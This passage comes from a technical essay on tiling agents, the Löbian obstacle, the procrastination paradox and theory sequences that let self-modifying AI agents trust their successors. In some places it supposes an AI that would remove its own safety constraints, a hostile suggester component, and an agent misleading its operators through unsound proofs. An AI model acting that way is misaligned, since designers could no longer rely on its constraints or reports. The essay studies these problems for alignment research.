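A1 can prove line 2 if its theory is stronger than A0's. Let T+1 be T with an extra axiom for each property φ: "for every number n, if T proves φ(n), then φ(n)". These axioms state the soundness schema for all numbers at once, which A1 needs because it does not know which numbers A0 will write. If A1 reasons in T+1 and A0 in T, line 2 follows immediately and A1 can build A0.

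T+1 cannot prove its own soundness either, so an agent A2 that wants to build A1 needs a theory T+2, which adds the same kind of axioms about T+1. A0, the last agent in this chain, can still write to the registers, but it cannot approve a successor that reasons in T.

This weakening occurs whatever theories are chosen. Suppose the parent's theory S proves "if U proves φ, then φ" for every sentence φ, where U is the successor's theory. Whenever U proves φ, S proves that U proves φ, and therefore proves φ too. S also proves that U is consistent, which U cannot prove if it is consistent. The theorems of a consistent U must therefore be a proper subset of the theorems of S. Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states the obstacle in this form.

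An agent that starts with T+1,000,000 can have a million generations of successors before it reaches T. That would be enough for the tens of changes Christiano expects, but not for the billions Fallenstein has in mind.

Starting with an infinite index does not help. Ordinals extend the counting numbers past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω+1, ω+2 and eventually ω+ω. The theory T+ω contains the axioms of every T+n with n finite, so it can prove each of those theories sound. But an agent that uses T+ω has to give its successor one particular T+n. It can make n as large as it likes, but from then on only n generations remain. An agent that starts at ω+ω has to choose a finite number twice, once to get below ω+ω and again to get below ω. Larger ordinals allow more such choices, but every decreasing sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps.

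### What a weaker theory can no longer prove

A successor with a weaker theory also can't prove some theorems of ordinary mathematics. The standard example involves Goodstein sequences. To make one, we write a number as a sum of powers of 2, and write the exponents in the same way. Then we change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. We write the result in the same way using powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1 again, and continue with larger bases.

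The sequence that starts at 3, which is 2 + 1, goes 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. If the sequence starts at 4, which is 2², the next term is 3³ − 1 = 26. In powers of 3, 26 is 2×3² + 2×3 + 2, so the next term is 2×4² + 2×4 + 2 − 1 = 41. The next two terms are 60 and 83. This sequence keeps growing for an extremely long time and takes more than 10^121,000,000 steps to reach 0.

Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA cannot prove this. PA can prove it for any single starting number, and can also prove the statement "for every n, PA proves that the sequence from n reaches 0". But PA cannot get from that statement to "for every n, the sequence from n reaches 0". The extra axioms of PA+1 allow that step, so PA+1 proves Goodstein's theorem.

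Suppose A1 reasons in PA+1, A0 reasons in PA, and each must prove that a program stops on every input before running it. A1 could run a program that takes a number and follows its Goodstein sequence to 0, but A0 could not, even if it were much faster than A1 and better at finding proofs. Software rarely needs mathematics this strong, so the loss over one or two generations might never matter in practice. A long chain of successors would lose far more and would still eventually end.

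### An untrusted suggester and a trusted verifier

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff divide an agent into a suggester, which proposes acts together with proofs, and a verifier, which performs an act only if its proof is valid and shows that the act meets the criterion. Line 1 of A1's argument depends only on the verifier, so A1 does not need to understand A0's suggester. The suggester could be a neural network, a random search or even a program trying to cause harm.

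A hostile suggester might propose 1 and 1 with a forged proof, but the verifier would reject it. The suggester might also find 2 and 6 but not propose them. The registers would then stay at 0, which is ∅, an outcome A1 has already accepted. The suggester cannot mislead the verifier by withholding information, because adding premises never makes a valid proof invalid. Logicians call this property monotonicity. Probabilistic reasoning lacks it, so the arrangement does not carry over to agents that maximise expected utility.

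The division also makes it easier to see how a less capable parent could approve a more capable successor. All the extra ability can go into the suggester, while A1 has to understand only a proof checker. But the suggester must have no way to reach the registers or alter the verifier except by submitting proofs. G must also cover everything the parent cares about, since a hostile suggester could choose any act that achieves G. In the register example, its only choice is which number goes first. If the goal were instead to deliver a parcel by noon, the suggester could pick the route that did the most damage.

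### How a successor can acquire extra goals

The model also allows a successor to have a stricter goal than its parent. Suppose A1 considers a design that writes a pair only if T proves both that the pair achieves G and that the larger number is in the first register. Every pair this successor could write achieves G, so if A1 can approve the plain A0, it can approve this design too.

The successor then judges its own successors by the combined goal, so the addition is permanent. Later generations can add more goals, but none can drop G. Some additions would make a successor useless. If the extra goal were to have an odd number in the first register, no pair could satisfy both conditions, because 2 and 6 are even. The successor would never write anything, and A1 would still approve it because the result would be ∅.

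This happens because A1's criterion only distinguishes acceptable outcomes from unacceptable ones. An agent that compared outcomes would see that the plain A0 might earn $20, while the successor that wants an odd number never can. The proof therefore rules out acts that would harm A1's goal, but does not ensure that later generations will pursue it with any success.

### Three requirements that create the obstacle together

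The obstacle depends on three requirements, and an agent that gives up any one of them can avoid it. One is the Vingean principle, without which A1 could work out which pair A0 will write and would not need line 2. But A1 cannot do this for the millionth generation, because agents far more capable than A1 will have designed it. A1 can approve a chain of that length only by a general argument that each agent will reason correctly about the next.

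Another requirement is tiling, which means that an agent can approve a successor of its own design. A parent with T+1 can approve a successor with T, but the successor does not share the parent's design. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Abram Demski, who has continued the work on tiling, considers an architecture "no good" in some sense if an agent built on it would, given the choice, turn itself into something that does not match it. For example, designers could not rely on an AI's safety constraints if the AI would remove them when it had the chance.

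The last requirement is the naturalistic principle, which asks an agent to treat itself as part of the world and judge changes to its own code by the same criterion as any other act. An agent that ignores this principle can use a criterion with two clauses:

- An external act, such as writing to the registers, is acceptable if it achieves G.
- An internal act, such as replacing the agent's own program, is acceptable if the resulting agent will perform an act only when T proves that act acceptable.

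The agent performs an act only when T proves it acceptable. If installing A0 counts as an internal act, A1 can approve it by reading A0's code. A1 only has to show that A0 acts on proofs, not that their conclusions are true. People who believe T is sound can conclude, reasoning outside T, that this design is safe. If T is sound, any rewrite it proves acceptable produces an agent that also acts only on proofs of acceptability, and the same holds for each later rewrite. Any external act that one of these agents performs will therefore achieve G.

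This approach requires a boundary between the agent and the rest of the world, which is hard to draw. Connecting a new processor might count as an internal or an external act. Building A0 on a separate computer is clearly external, so A1 would have to prove that it achieves G, which again requires line 2. So A1 could replace itself with A0 but could not build the same program next to itself. The boundary could also create a loophole, because an agent that isn't allowed to make a certain change to its code might build an outside device that makes the change for it.

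The internal clause can also approve an agent that never does anything useful. Suppose a rewrite produces an agent that only performs the same rewrite again. T can prove that if the rewrite is provably acceptable, then it is acceptable, so by Löb's theorem T proves that the rewrite is acceptable. For the registers the result is only ∅, but the procrastination paradox centres on the same kind of endless delay.

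A single clause for both kinds of act would remove the boundary. For example, an act might count as acceptable if it achieves G or if T proves it acceptable. But then T can prove, for every act, that if the act is provably acceptable, it is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves that every act is acceptable, including writing 1 and 1. Under this rule, "writing 1 and 1 is acceptable" is equivalent to its own provability. Leon Henkin had asked whether such sentences are provable, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Löb's theorem shows they are.

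### Objections

A common objection is that people trust their own reasoning despite Gödel's theorems, so an AI should be able to as well. Fallenstein told MIRI that people have never changed themselves on the relevant scale. Even switching from committed environmentalism to opposing it is a small change compared with altering the design of the brain. She also doubts that ordinary careful thought would preserve a person's values through a long chain of deeper changes. If someone did manage it, she thinks they would have done it by proving theorems and having a computer check them.

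Her replies cast doubt on whether human self-trust is reliable enough, but they do not show that all justified self-trust must rest on formal proof. People believe that PA is sound without deriving this from PA, and the belief seems reasonable. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* explores a related possibility, a reasoner that makes estimates it can later withdraw. If such a reasoner learned that an argument for some conclusion existed, it could change its estimate before seeing the argument, and change it back if the argument turned out to be bad. The paper describes it as plausible that such a reasoner could trust itself, since Löb's theorem does not seem to apply. But the paper does not offer a finished agent, and an estimate that the agent might withdraw is a weaker basis than a proof for an irreversible rewrite.

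A1 can order A0 to act only on proofs in T, and line 1 of its argument states that it has. The order doesn't remove the obstacle, because it determines only how A0 will behave, and A1 still needs to know that what T proves is true. The order may satisfy the programmers because they already believe T is sound, but it could satisfy A1 only if A1's criterion changed, as it does in the version with two clauses.

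Loosening the criterion by one step does not solve the problem either. Suppose an agent may perform an act if T proves that T proves the act achieves G. A1 could then approve an A0 that uses the original, stricter criterion. If A0 uses the looser one, A1 can show only that T proves that T proves that T proves A0's act achieves G, which is one more layer of proof than the criterion allows. A1 would need a still looser criterion to approve this A0, but it could not approve a successor that used that new criterion.

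A more serious proposal is to keep the top level (the verifier, the theory and the goal) fixed and let the agent improve only its suggester. The verifier would check every proof itself before acting, so it would never have to infer that a statement is true from the fact that another agent has proved it. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* similarly suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean limiting which parts of its code it may rewrite.

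The proposal also came up in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2013 announcement of the paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. One commenter described an AI with fixed algorithms for thinking and deciding, and a store of beliefs that could change. The commenter also pointed out that this design has a weakness, because a goal written into the fixed part only makes sense given certain beliefs, and those can change.

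A fixed top level avoids the obstacle as long as every act passes through the same verifier. This might be enough for a system with a narrow job and a limited lifespan. It would seriously restrict an agent that wanted to send an independent machine too far away to wait for approvals, or to replace a slow verifier with a faster one.

The obstacle also returns when the agent plans ahead, even if it never changes its code. Suppose it is deciding whether to buy a sensor today so it can act on the readings tomorrow. To prove that the purchase will lead to G, it has to conclude that whatever it proves tomorrow will be true, which is line 2 with its future self in place of A0. Another commenter in the same discussion similarly argued that a sophisticated agent should look for information because it expects to make better decisions with it, not because of a built-in rule that information is good.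 So a fixed top level solves the problem of rewriting the suggester, but not the general problem of relying on one's own later reasoning.

### What the model is for

Yudkowsky wrote in the announcement that the paper's content was "very far off from how a realistic AI would work". The agents reason in first-order logic, the kind used in PA, and he called it a poor fit for most real environments apart from the inside of a computer chip. He compared the work to describing how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfect chess. Such a description would be a long way from building Deep Blue, he argued, but anyone who could not give it would be confused about chess itself. He added that he could not be certain the comparison holds for self-modifying AI.

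Yudkowsky also conceded in the discussion that it was neither obvious nor certain that work on Löb's theorem would bring anyone closer to a safe AI. He said that whoever built one might solve the problem as a side effect of other work. A critic replied that there were so many possible models of AI that work on any one of them was unlikely to prove relevant. The critic argued that it would be just as reasonable to model a self-improving AI on the Chinese economy, or on a chess program that adjusts how it scores positions. Yudkowsky answered that a paper about an economy that reproduced itself with stable underlying prices would interest him too. He thought a first formal model was useful because people could then say exactly what it failed to do.

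His defence is reasonable as long as people do not treat the model's limits as limits on AI in general. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to this when it takes the obstacle to forbid full certification of a successor and proposes approximate trust over a limited period instead. The theorem rules out only a general proof, in a consistent theory, that everything provable in that theory is true. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, though he did not show that such agents would approve successors of their own design.

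## The procrastination paradox

The Löbian obstacle stops A1 from proving that whatever its successor proves is true. An obvious response is to give A1 that statement as an axiom, but Fallenstein and Soares showed in 2014 that an agent with this axiom can put off its goal forever. They used a case that Yudkowsky had described in his note "The Procrastination Paradox", one of the workshop reports listed in MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013).

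### The button

An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. Time passes in an endless series of steps. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will run the same program in exactly the same situation at the next step.

Pressing is the agent's default. It waits only if it finds a proof, in its theory T, that a later version of itself will press the button. T includes the soundness schema for T itself. Write Later(n) for "some version presses the button after step n". At step n, the agent reasons as follows:

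1. The version at step n+1 will either press the button or find a proof in T of Later(n+1).
2. If T proves Later(n+1), then Later(n+1) is true.
3. So either the version at step n+1 presses the button, or some version after it does.
4. Either way, Later(n) is true.

Line 1 comes from the agent's own program, line 2 is an axiom, and the rest follows by simple logic. The lines prove Later(n), so the agent waits. The next version can give the same argument with n+1 in place of n, so it waits too. Every later version does the same, so no version ever presses the button.

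The name compares the agent to a person who always plans to do a task later. The agent, however, delays pressing the button only because it has a proof that waiting is harmless, not because it is averse to pressing it.

Fallenstein and Soares put the argument in terms of expected utility. Pressing is worth 1, and waiting is worth whatever the next version's action is worth. If every version waits, this definition only sets the value of waiting equal to itself, so any number satisfies it. T proves that the value is at least 1, even though the button is never pressed and the agent achieves nothing.

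### Where the reasoning goes wrong

Line 2 is false, because T proves Later(n+1) but no version presses the button after step n+1. Line 1 is true because every version finds its proof, and lines 3 and 4 follow from the lines before them.

Line 2 is less safe than the designers' trust in T suggests, because they trusted T as it was before they added the schema. The next version will use the enlarged theory, so the schema has to cover it, and the enlarged theory proves more than the old one. In particular, its proof of Later(n+1) uses line 2 again, one step further on. The proof of Later(n+2) does the same, and so on without end.

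Later(n+1) implies Later(n), so each version's conclusion would be true if the next version's were. But all of these implications can hold even if no version ever presses the button. At least one version would have to prove that the button will be pressed without relying on a later version's proof, for example by committing itself to press at step 50. Every version can avoid doing this because Line 2 allows it to infer that a conclusion is true from the existence of a proof, whatever that proof relied on.

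### A false belief that no step refutes

By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a theory that contains its own soundness schema is inconsistent, so this agent could prove anything. The paradox also arises in consistent theories, so it does not depend on this inconsistency.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff introduced an infinite sequence of theories T₁, T₂, T₃, …, each proving the soundness schema for the next one rather than for itself. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, points out that these theories are consistent but unsound. If the version at step n reasons in Tₙ, the four-line argument still works with Tₙ₊₁ in line 2, so every version again waits.

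T₁ then proves that some version presses the button. For each step, it also proves that the version at that step waits, because PA can reproduce that version's decision calculation. Any finite number of these statements are consistent with one another, since the press could still come at a later step. But together they make T₁ ω-inconsistent. It fits only structures with extra numbers beyond all the ordinary ones, where the press happens at one of the extra numbers, after every step that will ever occur.

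If a goal is that something never happens, and the environment is computable, a consistent theory that includes PA cannot prove that the goal is met when it isn't. Such a theory can, however, prove a false statement that something happens at some time. Suppose T₁ proved that no version would ever break the button, but the version at step 40 broke it. By computing events up to step 40, T₁ could also prove that the button broke, so it would be inconsistent.

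Choosing different theories would not make complete trust safe. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) describes a similar sequence by the logician Albert Visser, in which each theory proves the whole soundness schema for the next. Visser's theories are consistent too, but they prove false "at some time" statements. The paper also cites a theorem by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh, which implies that no computer program can list an endless sequence of sound theories in which each proves the next one's whole soundness schema. Agents that build one another need a sequence that a program can list, so an endless line of them can trust their successors without error only if they limit that trust to certain kinds of statement.

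### The comparison with Yablo's paradox

Suppose each version knew the future without having to prove anything about it, and pressed the button if and only if no later version would. No sequence of choices satisfies this rule. If the version at step 1 presses, all later versions must wait. But the version at step 2 waits only if a later version presses, which is a contradiction. The same argument applies to every other step, so no version can press. But if no version presses, the rule requires the version at step 1 to press.

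This argument has the same structure as a paradox by the philosopher Stephen Yablo, which uses an endless list of sentences, each asserting that all the later ones are untrue. Replacing "presses" with "true" and "waits" with "untrue" gives Yablo's reasoning. His paradox resembles the liar paradox, "this sentence is false", but each sentence refers only to later ones, never to itself. This may explain why replacing T with the sequence T₁, T₂ and so on does not help. No theory in the sequence proves its own soundness, but each still relies on the next, without end.

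The button agents avoid contradiction because they act on proofs, and a proof can have a false conclusion. *Yablo's Paradox And Arithmetical Incompleteness* (2011) similarly replaces truth with provability in Yablo's list. Versions of the list modelled on Gödel's sentence, "I am not provable", are undecidable. A version modelled on Henkin's sentence, "I am provable", is provable by Löb's theorem. The agents' argument is closest to the Henkin version, since each conclusion relies on the provability of the next. But Henkin's sentence is about its own provability, so a proof makes it true, while a proof that someone will press the button does not ensure that anyone does.

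### Acting now, deadlines and discounting

A simple remedy is to make the agent press whenever pressing is at least as good as waiting. Nothing can be better than achieving the goal for certain, so the agent presses at step 1. This works only because the agent has no reason to wait. Suppose pressing pays $1,000, and waiting pays 50 cents at step 1, 25 cents at step 2, and half the previous amount at each later step. Each version can use line 2 to prove that the $1,000 will come anyway, so waiting looks slightly better, and the agent waits forever and collects less than a dollar.

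A deadline is more robust. If the agent or one of its successors has to press the button by step 100, the version at step 100 has no later version to rely on, so it presses. Earlier versions can safely leave the job to it, provided each can trust the next one's theory. A finite sequence of successively weaker theories has the same effect. An agent that starts with T+7 can wait seven times, with each successor using the next weaker theory. The eighth version reasons in plain T, cannot justify waiting, and presses the button.

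But a fixed deadline rules out any better plan that would take even slightly longer, and if the agent can choose the deadline later, it may put off choosing. *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, an online discussion of a related construction, describes a compromise based on ordinals. The agent has to finish eventually, but has some time before it must set a deadline. For example, an agent counting down from ω+3 reaches ω after three steps, and at the next step it must choose a finite number of remaining steps. According to the discussion, some goals remain hard to express this way, for reasons closely related to the paradox.

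Discounting makes a reward worth less the later it comes. If pressing now is worth 1 and each step of delay reduces that value by 1 per cent, waiting is worth at most 0.99, so the agent presses at once. It would also refuse the small payments for waiting, since 50 cents does not make up for losing $10. For waiting to be worth 1 now, the next version's prospects must be worth about 1.01, and those of the version 100 steps later about 2.7. If utility has an upper limit and every version waits, the required value eventually exceeds that limit.

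Discounting is useful beyond this one example. Fallenstein and Soares show that if rewards are computable, the claim that one action's total discounted reward is at least as high as another's is equivalent to a claim about all finite periods. The comparison therefore has the logical form of a "never" statement, and a consistent theory that includes PA cannot prove a false statement of that form. Even an agent that used the unsound theory T₁ would not be misled in such a comparison.

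Discounting changes what the agent wants, however. At 1 per cent a day, a benefit 1,000 days away must be more than 20,000 times as large as one today to count equally. The risk of breakdown is a milder reason for haste. If the agent has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking down irreparably at each step, waiting is worth at most 99.9 per cent as much as pressing, even if the agent does not care about delay itself. This risk also partly answers the objection that no real agent has infinitely many steps, although an agent that relied on line 2 could still waste all the steps it had.

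An agent can also delay forever without relying on a false proof. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent with a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step but takes a fixed amount to maintain. Once the reservoir is large enough, using it one step later is better than using it now, so there is no best time to stop, and an agent that expects unlimited time never uses it. A 1 per cent discount per step would not help, since the reservoir's discounted value would still grow by a factor of 1.98 each step. Fallenstein and Soares's formal model excludes this case by limiting utility to 1.

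None of these remedies removes line 2 from the theory. An agent with a deadline for the button could still use T₁ to prove that some program will finish when it will actually run forever, and could suspend its other work while it waits. Discounting would protect the agent when it compared computable rewards, but not when it used such a theorem for something else, such as telling its operators that the program would finish. To remove the unsound reasoning, designers have to restrict which of a successor's proofs the agent accepts as true.

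### Too little trust and too much

The Löbian obstacle is useful here. An agent that reasons in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, has no axiom like line 2, so it cannot prove that waiting is safe and presses the button by default. Fallenstein and Soares describe the obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox, and conclude that anyone who removes the obstacle must take care not to bring the paradox back.

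This gives two tests for any proposal: an agent should be able to approve an obviously safe rewrite, and it should press the button.

| What the agent assumes about its successor's theory | Can it approve safe rewrites? | What happens to the button? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that ZFC does not prove | No | The first version presses it |
| It is sound, and is the same as the agent's own | Yes, but unsafe ones too | No version presses it |
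| It is sound, and is weaker each time, starting from T+7 | Seven times | The eighth version presses it |
| It is sound, and is the next in the sequence T₁, T₂, … | Without limit | No version presses it |

*Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, written after a MIRI workshop, reports that some constructions already pass both tests but argues that this is not enough. One further problem is how an agent can trust its own past reasoning. If an agent proves a difficult theorem, writes it in a notebook and finds it a week later, it can conclude that it once had a proof but, for the usual Löbian reasons, not that the theorem is true.

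In another problem, an agent facing a hard decision sees an exact copy of itself choose an action in the same situation. Copying the choice would save work, since the copy acts only after proving that an action is safe. A commenter objected that a reliable predictor could then get the agent to do anything by telling it that it was about to do it. The agent would infer that the action must be safe and perform it. The commenter wanted every decision to depend on some particular version having done the checking, which never happens in the button problem. The author accepted the point and limited the problem to copies that had reached the decision on their own.

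## Two constructions that let trust continue indefinitely

The Löbian obstacle stops a parent from approving a successor that uses the same theory as the parent, and a parent that starts from T+7 can approve only seven generations. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper contains two constructions that remove this limit. Herreshoff devised an endless sequence of theories in which each proves the next one sound. This is the sequence that lets the agents in the procrastination paradox wait forever. Fallenstein devised a single theory that every generation can use, containing an extra number whose value no agent ever learns.

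### Why the simplest endless sequence fails

Suppose U0 consists of PA and the soundness schema for U1, U1 consists of PA and the soundness schema for U2, and so on. No theory contains its own soundness schema, so Löb's theorem does not obviously apply. Exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind, although the definition looks circular because each theory's axioms refer to the next theory. Stiennon wrote up a proof of this by Will Sawin and Fallenstein in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*.

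Unfortunately, every theory in that sequence is inconsistent. Let I be the sentence "every theory in the sequence is inconsistent". PA can carry out this argument:

1. Suppose PA proves I.
2. Every theory in the sequence includes PA, so each one proves I, and therefore proves that the next theory is inconsistent.
3. Each theory also proves that the next one is consistent, because this follows from the soundness schema.
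4. So every theory in the sequence proves a contradiction, which is what I asserts.

PA has now proved "if PA proves I, then I", so by Löb's theorem PA proves I. Since PA's theorems are true, I is true, which makes the whole sequence worthless.

Herreshoff's repair blocks line 3, which requires PA to prove something about every theory in the sequence at once. Under the repair, each theory can prove the next one sound, but PA cannot prove that every theory does this.

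### Herreshoff's condition

Herreshoff's theories are T−0, T−1, T−2 and so on. Each contains PA and a conditional form of the soundness schema for the next. The condition, ψ(n), is "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF", where ZF is the set theory ZFC without the axiom of choice. For each property φ, T−n has the axiom

if ψ(n), then for every x, if T−(n+1) proves φ(x), then φ(x).

If ZF is consistent, no number codes a proof of a contradiction in it, so ψ(n) is true for every n. PA can prove ψ(n) for any particular n, since this only requires decoding n and checking the result. T−n can therefore discharge the condition and use the full soundness schema for T−(n+1). But PA cannot prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that statement means that ZF is consistent. Since ZF proves everything PA does, PA would then also prove its own consistency. So line 3 of the argument against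 the simple sequence fails here.

In the two-register problem, let A1 reason in T−0 and A0 in T−1. A1 reads A0's program and sees that it writes a pair only after T−1 proves the pair correct. A1 then checks that the number 0 does not code a contradiction in ZF, and concludes that any pair A0 writes will have sum 8 and product 12. A0 can then check the number 1 in the same way and approve a successor that reasons in T−2. A billion generations later, the check involves a ten-digit number, which is still easy. Every theory in the sequence includes PA, so every generation can use all of PA.

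The proof that T−0 is consistent starts by supposing that T−0 proves a contradiction. The last line of that derivation would be false, so some line must be the first false one. It can't be an axiom of PA, because those are true. It can't follow from earlier lines by a rule of logic, because those lines are true and the rules lead only from truths to truths. It must therefore be one of the new axioms. These are "if … then" sentences, which are false only when the condition is true and the conclusion is false, so ψ(0) is true and T−1 proves a false sentence.

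T−1's proof of that sentence also has a first false line. By the same reasoning, ψ(1) is true and T−2 proves something false. The argument repeats without end, so if T−0 is inconsistent, then ψ(n) is true for every n, which means ZF is consistent.

ZF can also carry out this argument, because it can define truth for sentences about whole numbers. If T−0 were inconsistent, ZF could check the proof of a contradiction and then prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent ZF cannot do this, so if ZF is consistent, T−0 is too. T−1 is then also consistent, because T−0 proves that it is. If T−1 had a proof of a contradiction, T−0 could check that proof and would contradict itself. Repeating this step shows that the rest of the theories in the sequence are consistent.

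Visser's 1988 sequence uses almost the same condition. In Łełyk and Walsh's version of his proof, the condition is that no number up to n codes a contradiction in ZF.

### A false belief about set theory

A drawback of the condition is that T−0 proves ψ(n) fails for some n, so an agent using T−0 is certain that ZF is inconsistent.

To see why, we can add the sentence "ψ(n) for every n" to every theory in the sequence. Each enlarged theory proves that the next one is consistent. If T−(n+1) refuted the added sentence, the sentence would be false, but the enlarged theory has it as an axiom. PA can prove this about all the enlarged theories at once, because they have the condition ψ(n) built in. The four-line argument then applies again, so every enlarged theory is inconsistent, and T−0 must therefore refute the added sentence.

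The agent could check numbers one by one indefinitely, proving that each does not encode a contradiction in ZF, and still be sure that a later number does. Suppose it costs $1 to run a program that searches for a contradiction in ZF, and someone offers the agent $20 when the program finishes. The agent can prove that the search will finish, so it pays the $1, but the program runs forever and the agent never receives the $20.

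The agent is also wrong about its own descendants. If ψ(n) failed for some n, the agent in that generation could no longer use T−n's axioms about T−(n+1), so it could not approve its successor. The first agent therefore expects this to happen eventually, at a point it cannot predict, but it never does.

### A sequence without false theorems

At the December 2013 workshop, Fallenstein and Christiano found a more modest sequence of theories, S0, S1, S2 and so on, in which each theory proves that the next one is consistent, but not that everything the next one proves is true. Each Sn is PA with one extra axiom, "if ψ(n), then S(n+1) is consistent", where ψ(n) now refers to ZFC.

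The consistency proof starts by supposing, inside ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. Then there is a smallest number n that codes a contradiction. The extra axiom of Sn has a false condition, so Sn proves no more than PA. S(n−1) is therefore equivalent to PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent", S(n−2) adds that this enlarged theory is consistent, and so on down to S0. ZFC can prove all of these theories consistent, so it proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, S0 is consistent. The rest of the argument is the same as for T−0.

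These theories are sound as well as consistent. The only axiom that Sn adds to PA is that the next theory is consistent if a certain condition holds. The condition always holds and the next theory is consistent, so the axiom is true. An agent that uses S0 has no false beliefs about set theory, but it cannot prove that ZFC is consistent.

As with the registers and the broken button, consistency is enough for goals whose failure a finite calculation would reveal, so A1 can approve A0 using these theories. The same goes for a goal such as never destroying the world, provided a bounded computation can determine whether the world still exists at any given time. A parent using these theories cannot conclude that someone will press the button just because its successor has a proof of it, so the theories do not support endless waiting. The parent also cannot rely on a successor's proof that a program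 will eventually stop.

By one measure, the successors cannot keep losing strength. Logicians measure a theory's strength by its proof-theoretic ordinal, which roughly marks how far along the ordinals the theory can justify induction. S(n+1) never has a larger ordinal than Sn, and no sequence of ordinals can decrease forever, so the ordinal stays the same from some generation onwards. Fallenstein considered it an obvious conjecture that all the theories have PA's ordinal, but had not yet checked.

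The construction also does not depend on set theory. Fallenstein notes that ψ(n) can instead be "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in S0". The sequence is then consistent if PA, PA with the axiom "PA is consistent", and each further theory in that series are all consistent. This makes the construction less arbitrary, because it no longer refers to a theory unrelated to the agent's work.

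### Which endless sequences exist

Haim Gaifman asked whether a program could list an endless sequence of theories, each proving the next consistent. Łełyk and Walsh cite Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay, who showed that it could, even if all the theories are sound. But by the four-line argument above, the theories cannot all be consistent if PA proves the general statement that each one proves the next consistent. Some condition like ψ, which PA can verify case by case but not in general, is therefore unavoidable. Trust also cannot pass around a circle, because if the last theory proved the first consistent, the first could combine all the proofs into a proof of its own consistency.

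Stronger kinds of trust are possible up to a definite point. A theory is 1-consistent if adding any true "never" statement to it produces no contradiction. Equivalently, every statement it proves of the form "for every number there is a number such that …" is true, provided a calculation can check the part after "such that". "This program stops on every input" and Goodstein's theorem both have that form. Pakhomov and Walsh showed that a program can list an endless sequence of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 1-consistent.

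A theory is 2-consistent if adding any true statement of the form "for every number there is a number" produces no contradiction. When such a theory proves something like "there is a step after which the registers never change", the statement is true. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can list an endless sequence of 2-consistent theories in which each theory proves that the next is 2-consistent.

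Their argument turns on removing the first theory from the list. Let D be the sentence "a program lists such a sequence", and reason in a modest theory of arithmetic with D as an extra axiom:

1. For every later place in the list, there is a proof in that theory that the next theory is 2-consistent. This is a true statement of the "for every number there is a number" form.
2. The first theory is 2-consistent, so adding that statement to it produces no contradiction.
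3. The first theory also proves that the second is 2-consistent.
4. With the statement added, the first theory therefore proves that the rest of the list is itself a sequence of the required kind, which makes D true.
5. So the first theory is consistent with D, and arithmetic is too, because the first theory includes it.

Arithmetic with D therefore proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, and arithmetic refutes D. The argument fails at line 2 for 1-consistent theories, because they only have to be compatible with true "never" statements, and the statement in line 1 has a more complicated form.

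Fallenstein's parable in *Naturalistic trust among AIs* shows what the theorem excludes. A mathematician has proved a result from the fact that her advisor proved it. The advisor's proof relied on her own advisor's in the same way, and so on back through infinitely many people. Although everyone in the line has a proof, nobody has ever shown that the result is true.

Łełyk and Walsh studied whether more complicated sequences can avoid the limit, and found that the answer depends on how each theory identifies the next. They constructed sequences of 2-consistent theories, and of theories with still stronger properties, but the definitions involve conditions that no program can decide in general, so these sequences are of little use to agents. An endless line of agents can still have error-free trust that covers statements such as "this program stops on every input".

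### A number that no agent learns

In Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, every generation uses the same theory, Tκ, instead of a sequence of theories, and a single proof has to work for every value of the number κ. The name comes from programming, where a parametrically polymorphic function works the same way on any type of data.

Tκ adds to PA a symbol κ, which stands for a whole number, and no axiom specifies which. For each property φ(x), which may itself mention κ, there is an axiom:

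if κ > 0, then for every x, if Tκ proves φ(x), then φ(x) is true with κ − 1 in place of κ.

If Tκ proves "the registers will be safe for κ steps" and κ > 0, then the registers will be safe for κ − 1 steps. If φ does not contain κ, lowering κ leaves φ unchanged, and the axiom becomes "if κ > 0 and Tκ proves φ, then φ". This is very close to the soundness schema, but Löb's theorem does not make Tκ inconsistent, because Tκ cannot prove that κ > 0.

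Induction shows that the axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 is false, so every new axiom is true. If all the axioms are true when κ is n, then so are all of Tκ's theorems, because logic preserves truth. What Tκ can prove does not depend on the value of κ, because proofs are just lists of symbols. When κ is n + 1, the new axioms are therefore true as long as Tκ's theorems are true with κ lowered to n. So the axioms are true for n + 1 as well, and hence for every number. Since its axioms can all be true together, Tκ is consistent.

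To use this theory, an agent needs a goal divided into time steps. Say that the registers are safe at a step if they hold either two zeros or a correct pair when it ends. An agent may act only if Tκ proves that the act will keep the registers safe for κ steps, starting with the present one. Suppose it considers spending one step to build a successor with the same theory and the same criterion. It can argue in Tκ as follows:

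1. If κ is 0, there are no steps to cover.
2. If κ is greater than 0, the first step is safe, because building the successor does not touch the registers.
3. The successor will then act only if Tκ proves that its act is safe for κ steps.
4. By the new axiom, that act is safe for κ − 1 steps.
5. The first step and the next κ − 1 steps make κ steps in all.

If the successor finds no proof, it does nothing and the registers stay as they are. The axiom takes away one step, but the successor starts one step later, so the two effects cancel. The successor can use the same argument to approve another agent, and the argument works for every generation.

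### Three generations with κ = 3

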